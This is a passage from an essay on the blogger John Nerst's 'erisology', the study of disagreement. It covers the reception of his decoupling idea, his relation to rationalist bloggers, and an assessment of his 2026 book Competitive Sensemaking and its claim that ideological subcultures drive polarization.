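The essay also brought Nerst invitations. Rationally Speaking released Julia Galef's interview with him on March 18, 2019. They discussed the Harris-Klein debate, "signal and corrective," why Twitter makes disagreement so hard, and whether one can learn anything from postmodernism. Less than three weeks later, *The Atlantic* published Jesse Singal's article on erisology, which introduced Nerst to a much larger audience. Nerst told Singal that his ideas were by then spread over 70 posts and 170,000 words.

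In *The New Science of How to Argue—Constructively*, Singal called decoupling "erisology at its best" and gave examples from both political sides. Readers pointed out inconsistencies in a *Rolling Stone* gang-rape story, which later turned out to be unreliable, but others rejected their doubts because people so often disbelieve women who report rape. Conservatives have attacked evidence that sexual orientation is inborn because it might make homosexuality seem normal. In both cases, people treated a factual claim as if it were the conclusion someone might draw from it. Singal also noted that researchers could easily test Nerst's belief that scientists decouple better than artists.

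Two political scientists whom Singal consulted were sceptical. Emily Thorson doubted that the problem called for a new discipline. She also argued that people who fight on Twitter mostly want to affirm their identity, often by demeaning someone else, rather than to understand each other, and that the conversation gives them what they want. This is a serious objection to teaching people about common pitfalls, although Nerst also suspects that much misunderstanding serves a social purpose. Samara Klar said that hostility is less common offline, and that people who expect to dislike a political discussion with an opponent often end up enjoying it. Nerst was cautiously optimistic too, and hoped that people would develop some "cultural immunity" to material designed to enrage them.

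Two readers with an interest in rhetoric responded differently to the article. In *Letters*, David M. Grant wrote that rhetoric had been doing the work of erisology for more than 2,500 years. Stephen Llano, who teaches rhetoric at St. John's University in New York, welcomed erisology as a call for more training in debate. He especially wanted people to practise losing arguments, which he considers an important democratic art. Singal replied that Nerst knew about the older fields and wanted to combine them, and that his free borrowing was typical of a kind of blogging that was dying out.

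The hosts of re:verb were much harsher in 2021. They placed Nerst near the "Intellectual Dark Web", a label for a group of commentators, including Harris, who complained of political correctness, and they saw an authoritarian agenda behind his rules for argument. That is hard to reconcile with his reservations about recommending even his own habits. Their criticism of decoupling was better. They compared it to "bracketing", the idea that people in a public debate should set aside their differences in status. The philosopher Nancy Fraser had argued in 1990 that this usually benefits those who already have the advantage. Klein's complaint about two white men discussing black people's intelligence is similar. The hosts also linked to Nerst's reply to his critics, "A Defense of Erisology".

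Todd Nief, another podcaster, also interviewed Nerst and shared a reading list that included the Harris-Klein essay and "The Nerd as the Norm". The conversation with Jarvis for the podcast Narratives followed in June 2021.

### His place among the rationalist bloggers

Nerst has much in common with the rationalist bloggers. He likes abstract models and new terms, hedges his claims, and is by temperament the kind of high decoupler he described. He also depended on them for his audience. Falkovich and Leong did much to spread his best-known idea, and Leong wrote that he had done so partly because Nerst had passed up the chance to post about it on LessWrong. One LessWrong reader wished someone could persuade Nerst to republish his work there.

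Nerst tried to describe how the quarrel looked to Klein, whereas a common rationalist response was to ask what mistake Klein was making. Nerst's reading in science studies had already accustomed him to people who refuse to separate science from its social setting. He did not quite manage to be neutral, as his use of the word "skill" shows, but he came closer than most people who later used his terms.

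## From a 2022 grant to the book Competitive Sensemaking

In June 2021 Nerst told Jarvis that he had outlines for about a hundred more posts, and that he meant the number literally. One would have expanded a footnote on the unease some people feel about trading with strangers. Another was about why people can know something and still not think of it when it matters.

The second idea also informed a curriculum he had been sketching for years, which he hoped would make understanding disagreement second nature. He said that people who are asked whether we should divide the world into "us" and "them" will say no and then do it anyway. He was unsure how to teach anyone to do better. He wanted disagreement to be a school subject, but he was sceptical about how much good school does and joked that nobody should ask him to reform it. He thought some people need its structure while others learn better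 on their own.

A book for the general public was more manageable, but it did not obviously suit him. He told Jarvis that he feels a need to hedge whenever he can't prove his point with something like mathematical precision. He rather envied writers who can be forceful and stylish about claims that are less certain than they sound. On a blog he could present everything as speculation, but that is harder to keep up for four hundred pages, especially under the subtitle he eventually chose, *An Upgrade to Common Sense on Disagreement*.

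### Four years instead of one

In 2022, Nerst got a grant to write *Competitive Sensemaking*. When he announced on Everything Studies that the book was finished, he did not name the funder or the amount. He had expected the book to take a year at most, because he already had a good number of essays and thought he only needed to put them together and add some connecting text. It took almost four years.

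Although the blog probably already contained at least as many words as the finished book, Nerst had difficulty making the essays fit together. The connecting text was supposed to be thin, but it kept growing because he had to work out how his ideas were related. A better picture of the whole required him to change the parts, which then changed the whole. He repeated this process "until convergence", a mathematical term for the point at which repeating a calculation no longer changes the result much. He ended up rewriting more, and adding more new material, than he had expected.

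Some of his best-known essays needed work before they could appear together. In his model of signal and corrective, opponents sincerely emphasize different things. In "The Prince and the Figurehead", people misread their opponents because doing so is unconsciously useful to them. Each idea makes sense alone, but a reader of both will want to know how to tell which one applies to a given quarrel. "Decoupling" was also a problem, because Nerst had second thoughts about the word. A blogger can leave such questions for later, and Nerst had about a hundred outlines he had not yet written up.

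Meanwhile, Nerst nearly stopped blogging. His last yearly summary, "2025: The Final Final Year", begins "I really mean it this time", so he had presumably promised to end the project before. In the opening lines, which Reletter reproduces, he wrote that for the last few years these summaries had been the only things he published on a blog that was once much more active.

Around the beginning of 2026, he sent out the 2025 summary through a free Substack newsletter, also called Everything Studies. He announced the book there about a month later. Email helps him reach readers who have had little reason to visit his site. As of March 2026, Reletter listed only these two issues.

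### What the book argues

*Competitive Sensemaking* came out in February 2026. It has 422 pages and costs $21.99 in print. Nerst also sells it as an ebook, including a version available outside Amazon. The publisher, Everything Studies Press, is almost certainly Nerst's own imprint, given its name.

The book starts from the idea that public debate is how societies think. If that is right, a society that argues badly will also be slow to discover its mistakes. Nerst wants to explain why public debate has become incoherent and polarized. His central claim is that people now develop their belief systems in ideological subcultures, which resemble academic disciplines but lack the norms that make academic debates work.

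The comparison has considerable merit. People in a discipline share a vocabulary, a set of important texts and many assumptions that they no longer argue about. This saves time, since a biologist who had to defend evolution in every paper would have little time for anything else. Online, libertarians or radical feminists can likewise spend years refining their ideas among people who already accept the basics. Newcomers feel that they are learning a subject, and to some extent they are, since they learn what the terms mean and which questions the group regards as settled.

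But scholars also have to define their terms, cite their sources and answer referees who are looking for mistakes, and a journal can reject their work. Hardly anyone has that power over political arguments on social media, where people often gain more by pleasing their allies than by persuading anyone else.

The word "racism" is a good example of what can go wrong. Many activists and some sociologists use it to mean a system that puts a group at a disadvantage, which can exist even where few people are hostile. Most other people use it to mean a person's prejudice. Each meaning seems obvious to the people who use it, so an activist and an outsider can misunderstand each other without either being stupid or dishonest. When the activist says that racism is everywhere, the outsider hears an accusation against nearly everybody and gets angry, and the activist takes the anger as confirmation.

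Quinn Lewandowski had described a similar case in the 2021 interview, in which a forum user could not believe that another user had never seen people make a certain claim. Lewandowski thought both were sincere, because one had seen the claim many times and the other had been reading different things. Nerst's explanation at the time was more about individuals, whom he compared to separate cultures.

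The book puts more weight on groups, which is probably an improvement. People's opinions on different subjects are correlated. An American's opinion on gun control, for example, is a fairly good guide to their opinion on climate policy, although the two subjects have little to do with each other. Subcultures that pass on whole sets of beliefs would explain this much better than unique personal histories, which on their own would leave opinions scattered.

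The comparison with universities is limited because academic norms work best within a discipline, whereas the quarrels Nerst worries about are mostly between groups. Economists and sociologists who study the same thing often ignore each other, and the sociobiology dispute went on for decades among scientists who were all subject to academic norms. Universities can function despite this because their departments don't have to agree. Political groups can't ignore each other in the same way, since they have to live under the same laws. Similarly, the rationalist blogs' unusually explicit norms for argument help their members talk to each other, but did not stop outsiders from finding "decoupling" suspicious.

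A polarization experiment published in 2018 gives the argument some support. The sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other political side. After a month, the Republicans had become more conservative, and the Democrats had hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect if contact between subcultures does little good without shared norms, though the experiment did not test contact between people who share them.

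Other findings make it harder to blame the internet. In 2017 the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. Nerst could reply that talk radio and cable news also create subcultures. That seems reasonable, but it would mean the problem is older than the "online world" he thinks we need to upgrade our understanding for.

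### The common sense he wants to replace

Nerst had told Jarvis that under the old common sense, we assume other people are like us and would react as we do. When they don't, we conclude that they are dishonest or just wrong. We seldom consider that they may have different background beliefs or care about different parts of the question. He called this lacking an explicit theory of mind, meaning that people don't deliberately work out how someone else's mind differs from their own.

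Psychologists know this pattern well. In the 1990s Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called it "naive realism", the belief that one sees the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased. This part of the upgrade is new mainly to the public, which fits what Nerst always wanted from erisology.

The book's other main questions also go back to subjects he had written or talked about before. One is why people draw such different conclusions from the same information, which his idea of signal and corrective was meant to explain. Another is why people feel and think differently in the first place, which had interested him since he began to wonder about taste in music. He also asks how beliefs and social organization affect each other. In 2021 he had suggested to Jarvis that farming may have made some kinds of disagreement possible, because it led to societies too large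 for everyone to know each other and have the same experiences.

Nerst calls the book deliberately "big picture". It ranges from a philosophical discussion of the present predicament of Western civilization to what it feels like for a single person to hold a belief or encounter someone else's. He admits that this scope means writing in broad strokes, but says he goes into detail where the argument needs it. He draws on philosophy, psychology, history, economics and sociology, much as he did in his degree.

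### Endorsements and first readers

Most of the published praise for the book comes from four writers whose jacket endorsements Nerst uses to promote it. These are not reviews, but they give some idea of what kind of book it is.

Kevin Simler compares Nerst to the later Wittgenstein, "for the chronically online". In his later work, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein held that many philosophical problems come from misunderstanding how we use words, and go away once we look carefully at how we use them. The comparison suits Nerst's treatment of phrases like "the War on Christmas". David Chapman thinks the book teaches people that they don't understand their opponents' worldview, or even their own. He adds that its secret topic is what we mean by "reality", which suggests that Nerst is still interested in science studies.

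Tom Chivers, who explained decoupling to newspaper readers in 2020, calls the book witty and curious and recommends it to people who want to get outside their "tribal mindset". Scott Alexander, much more briefly, calls it "a good start to the project of deconfusing yourself", which is friendly but does not endorse any of its claims.

Apart from the comments on its jacket, the book has drawn little response. An organizer of Fluidity Forum, a yearly gathering with many readers of Chapman's work, wrote in a post inviting applications for its September 2026 event that they had brought up the book at a meeting. The organizer thought it was central to the forum's goals. This shows real interest, but from people who already liked this sort of writing. Newspapers and journals rarely review self-published books, so Nerst may have to wait some time for a thorough assessment by someone outside his circle.

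Two readers who commented on Nerst's announcement already knew his work. One had very much enjoyed the Harris-Klein essay and was thinking of buying and reviewing the book. This reader expected to get a lot out of it but not to be able to discuss it with friends, and also asked whether Nerst had anything on Jubilee, a media company known for online videos in which one person debates a group of opponents. Jubilee would be a good test case for him, since the format brings subcultures together with hardly any of the norms he thinks they need.

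The other reader had bought the book because of Nerst's articles from the 2010s, and was disappointed. After skimming it, he or she could not tell whether it had a big thesis or anything new, and asked for a shorter account of what Nerst had worked out that isn't commonly known. Skimming is a poor way to judge a long book that took four years to put together, but the request is reasonable, since a busy person in a bookshop would probably want the same thing.

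Nerst had more or less predicted the complaint. In the announcement he wrote that the book "even has a thesis", but that its several parts don't easily make sense or sound impressive on a post-it note, so people would have to read the book. Simler's comparison offers a better defence. Wittgenstein thought that if anyone put forward theses in philosophy, everyone would agree with them, so there would be nothing to debate. A book that clears up confusions may likewise seem obvious to someone who looks only for its conclusions.

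That defence works for the parts about language and misunderstanding, but not for the claim about ideological subcultures. That claim can be stated briefly, and it is about how society works, so it could be wrong.
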